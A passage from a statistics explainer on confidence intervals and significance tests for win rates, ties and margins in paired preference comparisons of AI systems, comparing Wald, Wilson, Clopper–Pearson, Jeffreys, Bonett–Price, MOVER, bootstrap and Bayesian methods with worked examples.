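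*Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) offers a simpler version for 95% intervals, in which the analyst adds two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the Wald formula. The more general form, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds $z^2/2$ of each, which gives it the same centre as Wilson's interval. It is never shorter than Wilson's, and for 38 wins out of 60 the two agree to the first decimal place. With ten wins out of ten, the Agresti–Coull interval does not shrink to a single point, but its upper end is 104.3%, which an analyst would cut back to 100%.

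### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's interval of 1934 uses no bell curve. Its lower end is the value $p_L$ at which a result as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value $p_U$ at which a result as low would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=X}^{n}\binom nk p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{X}\binom nk p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

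Software solves these equations, giving ends of 49.9% and 75.4% for 38 wins in 60 decided comparisons. The lower end is 49.9% because, if that were A's true decided win rate, A would win 38 or more of 60 comparisons in 2.5% of studies. When every comparison is a win, the first equation becomes $p_L^{\,n}=0.025$, so the lower end for ten wins out of ten is $0.025^{1/10}$, or 69.2%.

People often call this interval "exact" because it uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true share is, and the coverage is usually higher.

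### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a probability distribution for the unknown share (the prior) and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, and in effect it adds half a win and half a loss to the data. After $X$ successes in $n$ observations, the updated distribution is

$$\text{Beta}\left(X+\tfrac12,\; n-X+\tfrac12\right),$$

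and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 38 of 60 that is 50.7% to 74.7%. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true share has a 95% probability of lying in this range, a statement that the other four intervals do not support.

The Jeffreys interval is also useful to people who reject Bayesian reasoning. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that it always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and removes most of that interval's excess width.

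| Method | 38 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 51.1% to 75.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 50.7% to 74.4% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 50.7% to 74.4% | 67.9% to 104.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 49.9% to 75.4% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 50.7% to 74.7% | 78.3% to 100% |

For 38 wins out of 60, only the Clopper–Pearson interval includes 50%, so the choice of method can affect whether A seems preferred. For ten wins out of ten, the Jeffreys interval is too optimistic because it excludes a true win rate of 75%, which would produce ten straight wins in 5.6% of studies. Brown and colleagues recommend replacing the Jeffreys limit with the Clopper–Pearson limit when every observation has the same outcome.

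The methods also give different intervals for a lopsided result in a larger study. The AI audiologist that won 107 paired ratings and lost 5 had a decided win rate of 95.5%. If the ratings were independent, the Wald interval is 91.7% to 99.4% and the Wilson interval is 90.0% to 98.1%. The Wilson interval extends further below the estimate than above it, which is sensible because the estimate is only 4.5 percentage points below the maximum of 100%.

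The same formulas work for the raw win rate and the win-or-tie rate, with $n=100$. A's Wilson intervals are 29.1% to 47.8% for the raw win rate and 68.9% to 85.0% for the win-or-tie rate. With 40% ties, the "no preference" values for these two rates are 30% and 70%, not 50%.

### How often the intervals contain the true share

An interval's coverage can be calculated exactly, without simulation, for any sample size and true share. With ten decided comparisons between equally preferred systems, the Wald interval contains the true share of 50% if A wins three to seven of them, and misses it if the split is eight to two or more lopsided. Such splits occur in 10.9% of studies (the p-value found earlier for an eight-to-two split), so the coverage is 89.1% rather than 95%.

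Brown and colleagues made such calculations for a wide range of cases and found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic as well as low:

| True share | Sample size | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 18 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 20% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 10.6% | 100 | 95.2% |
| 10.7% | 100 | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

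More data can make the Wald interval's coverage worse because the number of wins has to be a whole number. After 5 wins in 17, the interval reaches up to 51.1% and just contains 50%. After 5 wins in 18, it reaches only 48.5%, and by symmetry it also misses 50% after 13 wins in 18. If the true share is 50%, the extra comparison therefore lowers coverage by almost five points. The Wilson interval still contains 50% after 5 or 13 wins in 18, so its coverage with 18 comparisons is 96.9%.

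The coverage of every interval of this kind oscillates, but by different amounts. Brown and colleagues calculated that in very large samples with at least five expected successes, the worst coverage is 87.0% for the Wald interval and 93.6% for Wilson. Many textbooks consider five expected successes sufficient for using the Wald interval. With at least ten, the worst coverage is 90.5% for Wald and 93.8% for Wilson. Averaged over all true shares, the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is very close to 95% even in small samples, and that of Agresti–Coull is slightly above 95%.

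The Wald interval covers too little mainly because it is centred on the observed share and not shifted towards 50%. It usually isn't too short. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, show that it is longer on average than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals except when the share is near 0 or 1. For 38 of 60, the Wald interval is 24.4 percentage points wide and the Wilson interval is 23.7.

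Brown and colleagues (2001) recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find little difference between those two and the Agresti–Coull interval, which they recommend because it is the easiest to present.

### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage?

Statisticians who reject the Wald interval disagree about what should replace it because they interpret "95%" differently. Some require coverage of at least 95% for every true share, while others accept coverage that stays close to 95% and reaches it on average.

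In the invented study, no symmetrical method can have exactly 95% coverage if A's true decided win rate is 50% and 60 comparisons are decided. The Wilson interval excludes 50% when A wins 38 or more, or 22 or fewer, so its coverage is 94.8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval still includes 50% when the split is 38 to 22, so its coverage is 97.3%. A symmetrical method must either include or exclude 50% at that split, so its coverage cannot fall between these two values.

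George Casella, in a comment published with the 2001 article, wants 95% to be a guaranteed minimum, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agree, arguing that accuracy above the advertised level is preferable to accuracy below it. All three favour the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, a refinement of Clopper–Pearson that is shorter but still guarantees 95% coverage. Corcoran and Mehta calculate that with 25 observations the Jeffreys interval is at most 2.5 points shorter than the guaranteed ones, and they consider the guarantee worth the extra length.

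Brown and colleagues reply that the guaranteed intervals can be 8% or 10% longer, which they do not think is negligible. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". They also argue more generally that most statistical models only approximate reality, so an interval's real coverage is approximate anyway. In most other areas of statistics, people already understand "95%" this way.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated how much width the coverage guarantee adds. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals by about $1/n$ on average, almost regardless of the true share. With 60 decided comparisons, that is 1.7 percentage points. For an interval 20 points wide, a team would need roughly 96 decided comparisons with Jeffreys and about 10 more with Clopper–Pearson.

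Thulin also reports how low coverage can fall for intervals without guaranteed coverage. With 250 observations and true shares between 1% and 99%, the lowest coverage is about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. These low points usually occur when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. They matter little when comparing two similar systems, but they could matter for a rare event, such as experts rejecting both answers in under 1% of comparisons.

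Thulin answers the argument that all models are approximate by noting that the binomial model is often exactly right, for instance when a factory tests randomly chosen parts. It fits a preference evaluation less well, because the same people often rate several answers. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds only if the observations are independent, so it is weaker here than it appears. This is a reason to use the Wilson interval by default. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice if a regulator requires exact intervals, as some do, or if a false claim of preference would do enough harm to justify a slightly wider interval. Either way, the team should choose a method before it sees the counts, because a result such as 38 to 22 makes it tempting to pick the one that excludes 50%.

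### Evidence from AI evaluations

AI researchers still use the Wald formula widely, and some published guidance recommends it. In *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this has become a serious problem because evaluations are getting smaller. Older benchmarks had thousands of simple questions, but tests of expert work need expensive labels. A data set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost about $2 million, and a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions has only 75 tasks. The paper's examples score answers as right or wrong rather than as wins or losses, but the mathematics of a single share is the same.

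They tested the intervals on simulated data, where the true share is known. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. They calculated several intervals for every data set, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each contained the true rate. They repeated the procedure five times, and the results hardly changed.

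With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Coverage was even lower in smaller data sets.

The bootstrap also did badly, although people often recommend it for small or awkward data. The analyst draws thousands of new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and measures how much the share varies. These new data sets can't contain an outcome that the original lacks. If A wins ten out of ten, every resampled data set also has ten wins, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does.

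The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had close to the right coverage at all four sizes. The Bayesian interval is like the Jeffreys interval but uses a uniform prior, which adds one success and one failure instead of half of each. For 38 successes out of 60, it gives 50.6% to 74.4%. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true rate often enough but were wider than necessary.

The same failures appear in real results. Bowyer and colleagues recalculated intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. On both tests, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

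Two features of the simulation affect how far the results apply to preference studies. The true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many were near the extremes, where the Wald interval is least accurate. Win rates between competing systems tend to be closer to 50%. At exactly 50%, the Wald interval from 100 decided comparisons covers the true share 94.3% of the time, only slightly too low. The main simulation also drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so that method was bound to have the right coverage on average.

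To address the second point, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with true rates drawn from other distributions and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but they generally covered the true rate at least as often as the Wald intervals did. The Wilson interval's good results in the main simulation are more convincing than the Bayesian intervals' results because it assumes no prior.

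The Wilson interval is as good as the Wald interval in large samples and better in small ones, so there is no need to look for a sample size at which the Wald formula becomes safe. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works well enough once a sample is large, but they deny that there is a fixed threshold, and Brown and colleagues' figures for 591 and 592 observations support this. The Wilson interval takes one line in Python's SciPy library: `binomtest(38, 60).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. Without the `method` argument, SciPy returns the Clopper–Pearson interval.

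### The decided win rate has a random sample size

The decided win rate is $W/m$, where $m=W+L$ is the number of decided comparisons. The organisers chose to run 100 comparisons, but the number of decided ones can vary between studies. It was 60 in this study and might be 55 or 66 in a second. The formulas above treat $n$ as fixed, so it is not obvious that they still apply with $m$ in place of $n$.

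They do, because once $m$ is known, the ties carry no further information about how the decided comparisons split. Matsouaka and Coles give the result for matched patients. The probability of $W$ wins given $m$ decided comparisons is the multinomial probability of the three counts divided by the probability of $m$ decided comparisons:

$$\frac{\dfrac{N!}{W!\,L!\,T!}\,\pi_W^{W}\pi_L^{L}\pi_T^{T}}{\dfrac{N!}{m!\,T!}\,(\pi_W+\pi_L)^{m}\pi_T^{T}}=\binom{m}{W}Q^{W}(1-Q)^{L},\qquad Q=\frac{\pi_W}{\pi_W+\pi_L}.$$

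The terms involving ties cancel, leaving a binomial distribution with $m$ observations and a success probability of $Q$, the true decided win rate. An interval with 95% coverage for every possible $m$ also has 95% coverage across studies in which $m$ varies.

The win ratio equals $Q/(1-Q)$, so applying this formula to both ends of A's Wilson interval gives an interval of 1.03 to 2.90 for the win ratio. Pocock's group used the same conversion in 2012 but started from the Wald interval, which would give 1.05 to 3.09 here. Matsouaka and Coles advise against starting from the Wald interval in small and moderate samples.

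The correct sample size is therefore $m$, and using $N$ instead can make the interval much too narrow. For example, if 100 comparisons produce 12 wins, 5 losses and 83 ties, the decided win rate is 12/17, or 70.6%. With a sample size of 100, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 61.0% to 78.6%, which looks like a clear preference. With the correct sample size of 17, it gives 46.9% to 86.7%, which is more than twice as wide and includes 50%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 17 comparisons is 44.0% to 89.7%.

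The interval for wins among decided comparisons excludes the 83 ties, because a tie provides no evidence about which system wins when experts have a preference. The ties do show that experts seldom prefer either system, and they belong in the interval for the raw win rate, which is 12% with a Wilson interval of 7.0% to 19.8%.

Because the number of decided comparisons is random, a team also cannot know in advance how precise its decided win rate will be. With 100 comparisons and a true tie rate of 40%, the number of decided comparisons has a standard deviation of 4.9 and will fall between 50 and 70 in about 97% of studies. If the decided win rate is near 63%, the Wilson interval will be about 26 percentage points wide with 50 decided comparisons and about 22 with 70.

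## How is an interval calculated when ties count?

The Wilson interval and similar methods work for yes-or-no shares. The win margin and the half-credit win rate need other formulas because each comparison has three possible scores. For the margin, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1; for the half-credit rate, the scores are 1, one half and 0. Both are averages of these scores, and the width of their intervals depends on how much the scores vary between comparisons.

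### The variance of the win margin

The variance is the square of the standard error. For the share of wins, $p_W$, it is $\pi_W(1-\pi_W)/N$, and the share of losses, $p_L$, has the same formula with $\pi_L$. The margin is the difference between the two shares, so its variance also depends on their covariance, which measures how far they move together. A study with unusually many wins tends to have few losses, so the covariance is negative, at $-\pi_W\pi_L/N$. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

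$$\mathrm{Var}(p_W-p_L)=\frac{\pi_W-\pi_W^2}{N}+\frac{\pi_L-\pi_L^2}{N}+\frac{2\pi_W\pi_L}{N}=\frac{\pi_W+\pi_L-(\pi_W-\pi_L)^2}{N}.$$

The true probabilities are unknown, so the analyst uses the observed shares instead. For A's 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses, the variance is $(0.60-0.16^2)/100=0.005744$, and the standard error is 7.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 16-point margin gives the 95% Wald interval for the margin, which is +1.1 to +30.9 points.

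Treating wins and losses as two separate samples leaves out their covariance. The standard error is then only 6.4 points, and the interval of +3.5 to +28.5 is too narrow.

The formula also shows what ties do to precision. The three studies below each have 100 comparisons and a margin of 16 points:

| Wins, ties, losses | Standard error | 95% Wald interval for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 58, 0, 42 | 9.9 points | −3.3 to +35.3 |
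| 38, 40, 22 | 7.6 points | +1.1 to +30.9 |
| 18, 80, 2 | 4.2 points | +7.8 to +24.2 |

More ties narrow the interval for the margin but widen the interval for the decided win rate by reducing its sample size. In the third study, most comparisons have the same score, zero, so a repeat would probably give a similar average. Adding 100 very easy prompts that all end in ties halves A's margin to 8 points and, for the same reason, roughly halves the width of its interval, which then runs from +0.5 to +15.5.

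### The half-credit rate and the binomial error

The half-credit win rate is half the margin plus 50%. Adding a constant doesn't change a standard error, so the standard error of the half-credit rate is half that of the margin. For A, it is 3.8 percentage points, and the interval around 58% is 50.6% to 65.4%. An analyst can convert any interval for the margin to one for the half-credit rate by halving both ends and adding 50 percentage points.

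A common mistake is to enter the half-credit rate into a binomial formula as "58 successes in 100". The Wilson formula then gives 48.2% to 67.2%, which is about 4 points wider than it should be and includes 50%. Using Wilson instead of Wald doesn't help, because the mistake lies in the data and not in the formula. The binomial formula assumes that every comparison scored 0 or 1, but 40 of them scored one half, which is much closer to the average of 0.58. If $h$ is the half-credit rate and $t$ the tie rate, the correct variance is

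$$\frac{h(1-h)-t/4}{N}.$$

The binomial formula omits the $t/4$ term. With 40% ties, this omission makes a result from 100 comparisons look only as precise as one from 59. With 80% ties and the same half-credit rate, the binomial standard error is more than twice the correct one.

The opposite mistake, which is less obvious, makes the interval too narrow. It is to calculate an interval for the decided win rate $d$ and convert its two ends to margins using $(2d-1)(1-t)$, where $t$ is the tie rate. This treats the tie rate as known, although it would differ in another study. Matsouaka and Coles describe the converted interval as equivalent to the Wald interval for the margin, but its variance is smaller whenever there are ties and the margin isn't zero. For A, the converted interval is only slightly too narrow (+1.4 to +30.6 points). With 50 wins, 50 ties and no losses, however, the Wald interval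 for $d$ runs from 100% to 100%, so the converted interval shrinks to the single value of 50 points. The correct variance gives 40 to 60 points.

The formula with $t/4$ can also be used to check published results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained AI assistants on conversations with simulated users and compared the assistants in pairs. In one test, which used 1,024 conversations from a benchmark, an assistant won a conversation if its answer satisfied more items on a checklist, according to a vote of three AI judges. An assistant trained with a model that played the user had a "tie-accounted" win rate of 55.4% ± 2.7 points against the untrained version.

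Those figures are consistent with counting each tie as half a win. The two assistants' rates add up to 100%, which rules out a raw win rate if there were any ties. The binomial formula would give ±3.0 points for 1,024 comparisons, and leaving out ties would make the interval even wider. Solving the equation for $t$ gives a tie rate of about 21%, or between 18% and 24% allowing for rounding. A reader can therefore estimate the tie rate from the win rate, the interval and the number of conversations.

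### The same problem in paired yes-or-no data

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone compared chatbots, in a different setting. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each answer is right or wrong. A question that only A gets right is a win for A, and one that only B gets right is a loss. If both are right or both are wrong, the question is a tie. The difference between the two systems' accuracy is

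$$\frac{(\text{only A right})-(\text{only B right})}{N},$$

which is the win margin. Matsouaka and Coles draw the same connection for matched patients. Intervals for paired yes-or-no data therefore apply to preferences, as long as they need only the wins, the losses and the total. Some also use the split between "both right" and "both wrong", which has no counterpart in a preference study with a single tie option.

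### The Bonett–Price interval

Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published a simple adjustment in 2012. The analyst adds one win and one loss to the data, which raises the total by two, and then uses the Wald formula:

$$\tilde p_W=\frac{W+1}{N+2},\qquad \tilde p_L=\frac{L+1}{N+2},$$

$$(\tilde p_W-\tilde p_L)\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_W+\tilde p_L-(\tilde p_W-\tilde p_L)^2}{N+2}}.$$

For A, the adjusted shares are 39/102 and 23/102. Their difference is 15.7 points and the standard error is 7.6 points, so the interval is +0.9 to +30.5 points. The corresponding half-credit interval is 50.4% to 65.3%.

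The adjustment makes little difference with 100 comparisons, but it prevents the worst failure of the Wald formula. If all 20 comparisons in a study are ties, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that neither system is ever preferred. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss widens the interval to −12.6 to +12.6 points. The Bonett–Price interval can still extend past 100 points when nearly every comparison is a win, in which case an analyst would cut it off at 100.

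### The MOVER interval

Another approach starts from a Wilson interval for each share. In the invented study, these are 29.1% to 47.8% for wins and 15.0% to 31.1% for losses. Subtracting the highest plausible loss share from the lowest plausible win share gives −2.0 points, and subtracting the lowest from the highest gives +32.8 points. This range is too wide because it assumes that chance pushed both shares to their limits in the same study.

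The method of variance estimates recovery, or MOVER, combines the two intervals more carefully. It takes the distance from each estimate to the relevant end of its Wilson interval and uses that distance in place of 1.96 standard errors. Write $(l_W,u_W)$ and $(l_L,u_L)$ for the Wilson intervals and $D$ for the margin. The ends of the MOVER interval are

$$D-\sqrt{(p_W-l_W)^2+(u_L-p_L)^2-2\rho\,(p_W-l_W)(u_L-p_L)},$$

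$$D+\sqrt{(u_W-p_W)^2+(p_L-l_L)^2-2\rho\,(u_W-p_W)(p_L-l_L)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two shares, which the multinomial model gives as

$$\rho=\frac{-p_Wp_L}{\sqrt{p_W(1-p_W)\,p_L(1-p_L)}},$$

or zero if the denominator is zero. For A it is −0.42. At the lower end, the distances are 8.9 points for wins and 9.1 for losses, and the formula combines them into 15.1, so the interval starts at +0.9. At the upper end, distances of 9.8 and 7.0 combine into 14.2, so it stops at +30.2. (Anyone who copies the formula from Matsouaka and Coles should know that their upper end has a misprinted minus sign before the root.)

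A third option keeps the Wald standard error but calculates the interval on a stretched scale. The margin can't go below −100 or above +100 points, and the inverse hyperbolic tangent function, arctanh, maps that range onto the whole number line. Mao (2026), in *Predicting Win-Loss Probabilities for Composite Time-to-Event Outcomes*, uses it for clinical trials. The analyst calculates

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(D)\pm z\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}(D)}{1-D^2}$$

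and converts both ends back with the tanh function. The result always stays within the possible range. Doubling the ends before converting back and taking their exponentials gives an interval for the win odds, which for A is 1.02 to 1.87.

The methods give almost the same answer for the invented study, but they differ in smaller ones:

| Method | 38 wins, 40 ties, 22 losses | 8 wins, 12 ties, 0 losses | 0 wins, 20 ties, 0 losses |
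|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | +1.1 to +30.9 | +18.5 to +61.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Arctanh | +0.9 to +30.4 | +16.6 to +59.1 | 0 to 0 |
| Bonett–Price | +0.9 to +30.5 | +12.6 to +60.1 | −12.6 to +12.6 |
| MOVER with Wilson | +0.9 to +30.2 | +15.8 to +61.3 | −16.1 to +16.1 |

In the second study, A never loses. The Wald and arctanh formulas treat the observed loss rate of zero as the true rate, but a system that loses 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 comparisons without a loss. Bonett–Price and MOVER account for the possibility that the true loss rate may be above zero, so their intervals extend lower.

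### How the intervals do in small samples

Matsouaka and Coles tested the Wald interval against two versions of MOVER, one built from Wilson intervals and one from Agresti–Coull intervals. They simulated studies of 30, 50 and 100 comparisons with tie rates from 10% to 50% and true margins of 25, 37.5 and 50 points. For each combination they generated 100,000 data sets and counted how often each interval contained the true margin.

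With 30 comparisons, the Wald interval's coverage was between 92% and 95%, and most often 93%. Coverage for MOVER with Wilson intervals was between 94% and 97%. With 50 comparisons, coverage was 93% to 95% for Wald and 94% to 96% for MOVER. MOVER's interval was also usually narrower. For example, with 30 comparisons, 10% ties and a margin of 25, it was 61 points wide, while Wald's was 64. Wald was narrower in studies with large margins and many ties. By 200 comparisons, the widths were the same.

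A shortfall of one or two percentage points is mild compared with the Wald interval's failures for a single share. However, the simulations did not include margins near 100 points, which are the hardest case, or margins near zero, which are the most common case and are likely when both AI systems are good.

The choice of method can still change whether the interval includes zero. Matsouaka and Coles reanalysed a trial of a drug for a chronic liver disease, with 84 matched pairs of patients. When they compared only deaths, the drug had 10 wins, 71 ties and 3 losses, a margin of 8.3 percentage points. The Wald interval starts 0.1 points above zero, while the MOVER and Bonett–Price intervals start slightly below it.

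The same 84 pairs give a good reason to report the margin instead of the win ratio in a small study. The win ratio is 3.3, and the interval that Pocock's group proposed for it runs from 1.17 to 576. With only three losses, the data can't rule out a loss rate close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio. An interval for the margin avoids this problem because the margin subtracts losses instead of dividing by them.

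### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with repeated sampling from the data. For the invented study, a computer draws 100 results with replacement from the 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses, calculates their margin and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The percentile bootstrap interval spans the middle 95% of these margins, here about +1 to +31 points.

The bootstrap needs no algebra and works for summaries that have no simple variance formula. But, as with a single share, its intervals are too narrow when one outcome is missing from the data. With 8 wins, 12 ties and no losses, the bootstrap interval is +20 to +60 points, even narrower than the Wald interval. With 20 ties and no wins or losses, both ends of the interval are zero.

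In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) measured how much this matters in AI evaluations of 15 to 100 items. The paper introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses an interval based on the type and amount of data. Arawjo set the package's defaults by running simulations on yes-or-no scores, continuous scores and five-point ratings. Preference studies are structured like the paired yes-or-no data, where two systems answer the same items.

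Some of the data were synthetic. The true pass rates ran from 2% to 98%, the systems' results were correlated to varying degrees, and a dozen extra scenarios had nearly all the wins on one side. Other data came from real benchmarks. Arawjo took small random samples of the models' results and treated the result on the full benchmark as the truth. The coverage of two of the 95% intervals for paired yes-or-no data was:

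| Items | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Bootstrap, real data | Bonett–Price, synthetic data | Bonett–Price, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 83.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 80 | 87.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The synthetic figures are alarming largely because the scenarios are lopsided. In one of these, only system B is right 9% of the time, and only system A 0.1%. With 15 items, about 24% of samples consist entirely of ties. For each of those samples, the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true difference of 8.9 points. A comparison of two nearly identical versions of a model might look like this, but most preference studies have a reasonable number of both wins and losses.

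The real data are probably the better guide to such studies. On them, bootstrap intervals are poor with 15 items, somewhat too narrow with 30 and accurate with 80 or more. So the case against the bootstrap is strong for a few dozen comparisons but weak for a hundred. Even with a hundred, it has no advantage over a formula if the comparisons are independent.

For 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends these methods:

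- the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no share;
- Bonett–Price for the difference between two paired shares, and so for the win margin;
- a t-interval on a transformed scale for continuous scores;
- a Bayesian interval based on the normal distribution for differences between ratings on a short scale.

The package gives no intervals at all below 15 items.

For paired yes-or-no data, a modified version of an interval that May and Johnson proposed in 1997 was about a fifth narrower than Bonett–Price on the synthetic data. Its coverage averaged 96.2% but fell to 80% in the worst scenario. The lowest coverage for Bonett–Price was 91.7%, compared with 91.0% for a MOVER interval and 89.0% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired data. Each scenario had only 300 simulated data sets, so differences of a percentage point or two between these minimums mean little.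 A method whose true coverage is 95% would score 91.7% or lower by chance in roughly one scenario in a hundred.

Bonett–Price intervals are reliable but wider than they need to be at 15 items, where their coverage is 98% or 99%. Arawjo accepts this to err slightly on the side of caution. The method is a sensible default for a small preference study because the formula fits in a spreadsheet cell, it never gives an interval of zero width, and it adds almost no extra width at 100 comparisons. MOVER with Wilson intervals is a good alternative for a team that wants slightly narrower intervals at 30 or 50 comparisons.

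The bootstrap is still useful when comparisons are related, because it can resample whole groups of them. In the human part of their study, Suh and colleagues had 283 people each work on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants side by side and choose the better response at every turn, for at least five turns. One person's successive choices are likely to be similar, so the researchers resampled complete conversations instead of single choices.

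| Comparison | Half-credit win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a simulator based on real users' messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the same simulator, against training with a role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Trained with a role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

Each row has at least 90 conversations and a win rate fairly close to 50%, so the bootstrap should work well. The first result is almost the same as A's 58% in the invented study. Its win margin is 16.2 points, with an interval of 8.6 to 23.6. This interval is about half as wide as A's because the participants made at least 450 choices.

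### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis of wins, ties and losses extends the beta distribution from two outcomes to three. The extension is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each outcome. A uniform prior sets all three parameters to 1, so that every combination of win, tie and loss probabilities is equally plausible at the start. Updating it only requires adding the counts:

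$$\text{Dirichlet}(1+38,\;1+40,\;1+22)=\text{Dirichlet}(39,\,41,\,23).$$

To get an interval, a computer draws many random sets of win, tie and loss probabilities from this distribution, subtracts the loss probability from the win probability in each set, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. For A, the interval is about +1 to +30 points, nearly the same as the others.

The same draws answer other questions directly. The share of draws in which wins are more probable than losses is the probability of superiority. There is also a formula for it, because the decided win rate $Q$ has a beta distribution under this model:

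$$P(\pi_W>\pi_L)=P(Q>0.5),\qquad Q\sim\text{Beta}(39,\,23).$$

The probability that experts prefer A overall is 98%. This is different from A's win rate, which is 38%, and it doesn't measure the size of A's lead. Ties don't appear in the formula, so adding 100 easy prompts that all end in ties would halve A's lead but leave the probability at 98%. A buyer who cares only about a lead of more than 10 points can count the random draws in which A's lead exceeds 10 points, which lowers the probability to about 77%.

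Both figures depend on the prior. If earlier versions of the two systems were evenly matched, and the team gives this history the weight of 20 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses, the probability that A is superior is about 95%. Even the uniform prior can give a high probability in a very small study. After 3 wins, 7 ties and no losses, the distribution of $Q$ is Beta(4, 1), and the probability that A is superior is 15/16, or about 94%, although only three comparisons were decided.

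## How can we tell whether one system is preferred?

A won 38 comparisons and lost 22. The sign test uses only these 60 decided comparisons to calculate how often two equally preferred systems would finish at least that far apart. If they often would, A's lead is only weak evidence that evaluators prefer it.

### The sign test and McNemar's test

If the systems are equally preferred, A should win half of the $m=W+L$ decided comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt m/2$. The test statistic is the distance between A's wins and that average, in standard deviations:

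$$z=\frac{W-m/2}{\sqrt m/2}=\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}.$$

For A, it is $16/\sqrt{60}$, or 2.07. A bell curve has 3.9% of its area at least 2.07 standard deviations from the centre, so the p-value is 0.039. An exact version of the test replaces the bell curve with binomial probabilities. A fair coin has a 2.6% chance of landing heads 38 or more times out of 60, and doubling this to cover an equally large lead for B gives a p-value of 0.052. The two p-values fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

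John Arbuthnot used the sign test in 1710 on the births of boys and girls. Its name comes from replacing each difference with a plus or a minus sign.

In 1947 Quinn McNemar published a test with the same formula for paired yes-or-no data, where a win is a question that only A gets right. Matsouaka and Coles show that the test for wins and losses is McNemar's test. Software often reports $z^2$ instead of $z$, which is 4.27 for A, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the same p-value.

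AI researchers use both names, the sign test and McNemar's test. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, takes a majority vote of the annotators on each item and calls the item a tie if no option has a majority. It then runs an exact sign test on the remaining items. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses McNemar's test on 400 benchmark items to check whether methods for reducing an AI judge's biases make its verdicts more accurate.

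The standard deviation must come from the null hypothesis, in which A wins half the decided comparisons. The test that Pocock's group proposed in 2012 uses the observed win rate instead, which makes the standard deviation too small. For a split of eight wins to two, the 2012 test gives a p-value of 0.018, while the test based on $z$ gives 0.058 and the exact test gives 0.109. In simulations by Matsouaka and Coles, the 2012 test produced too many false positives (findings of a difference where none exists) in studies of 100 comparisons or fewer. The test based on $z$ kept the false positive rate close to 5%.

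### Why ties leave the test but stay in the result

An analyst can also derive the test from all 100 comparisons, without dropping any. If wins and losses are equally likely, the standard error of the win margin is $\sqrt{(W+L)/N^2}$, so

$$z=\frac{(W-L)/N}{\sqrt{W+L}/N}=\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}.$$

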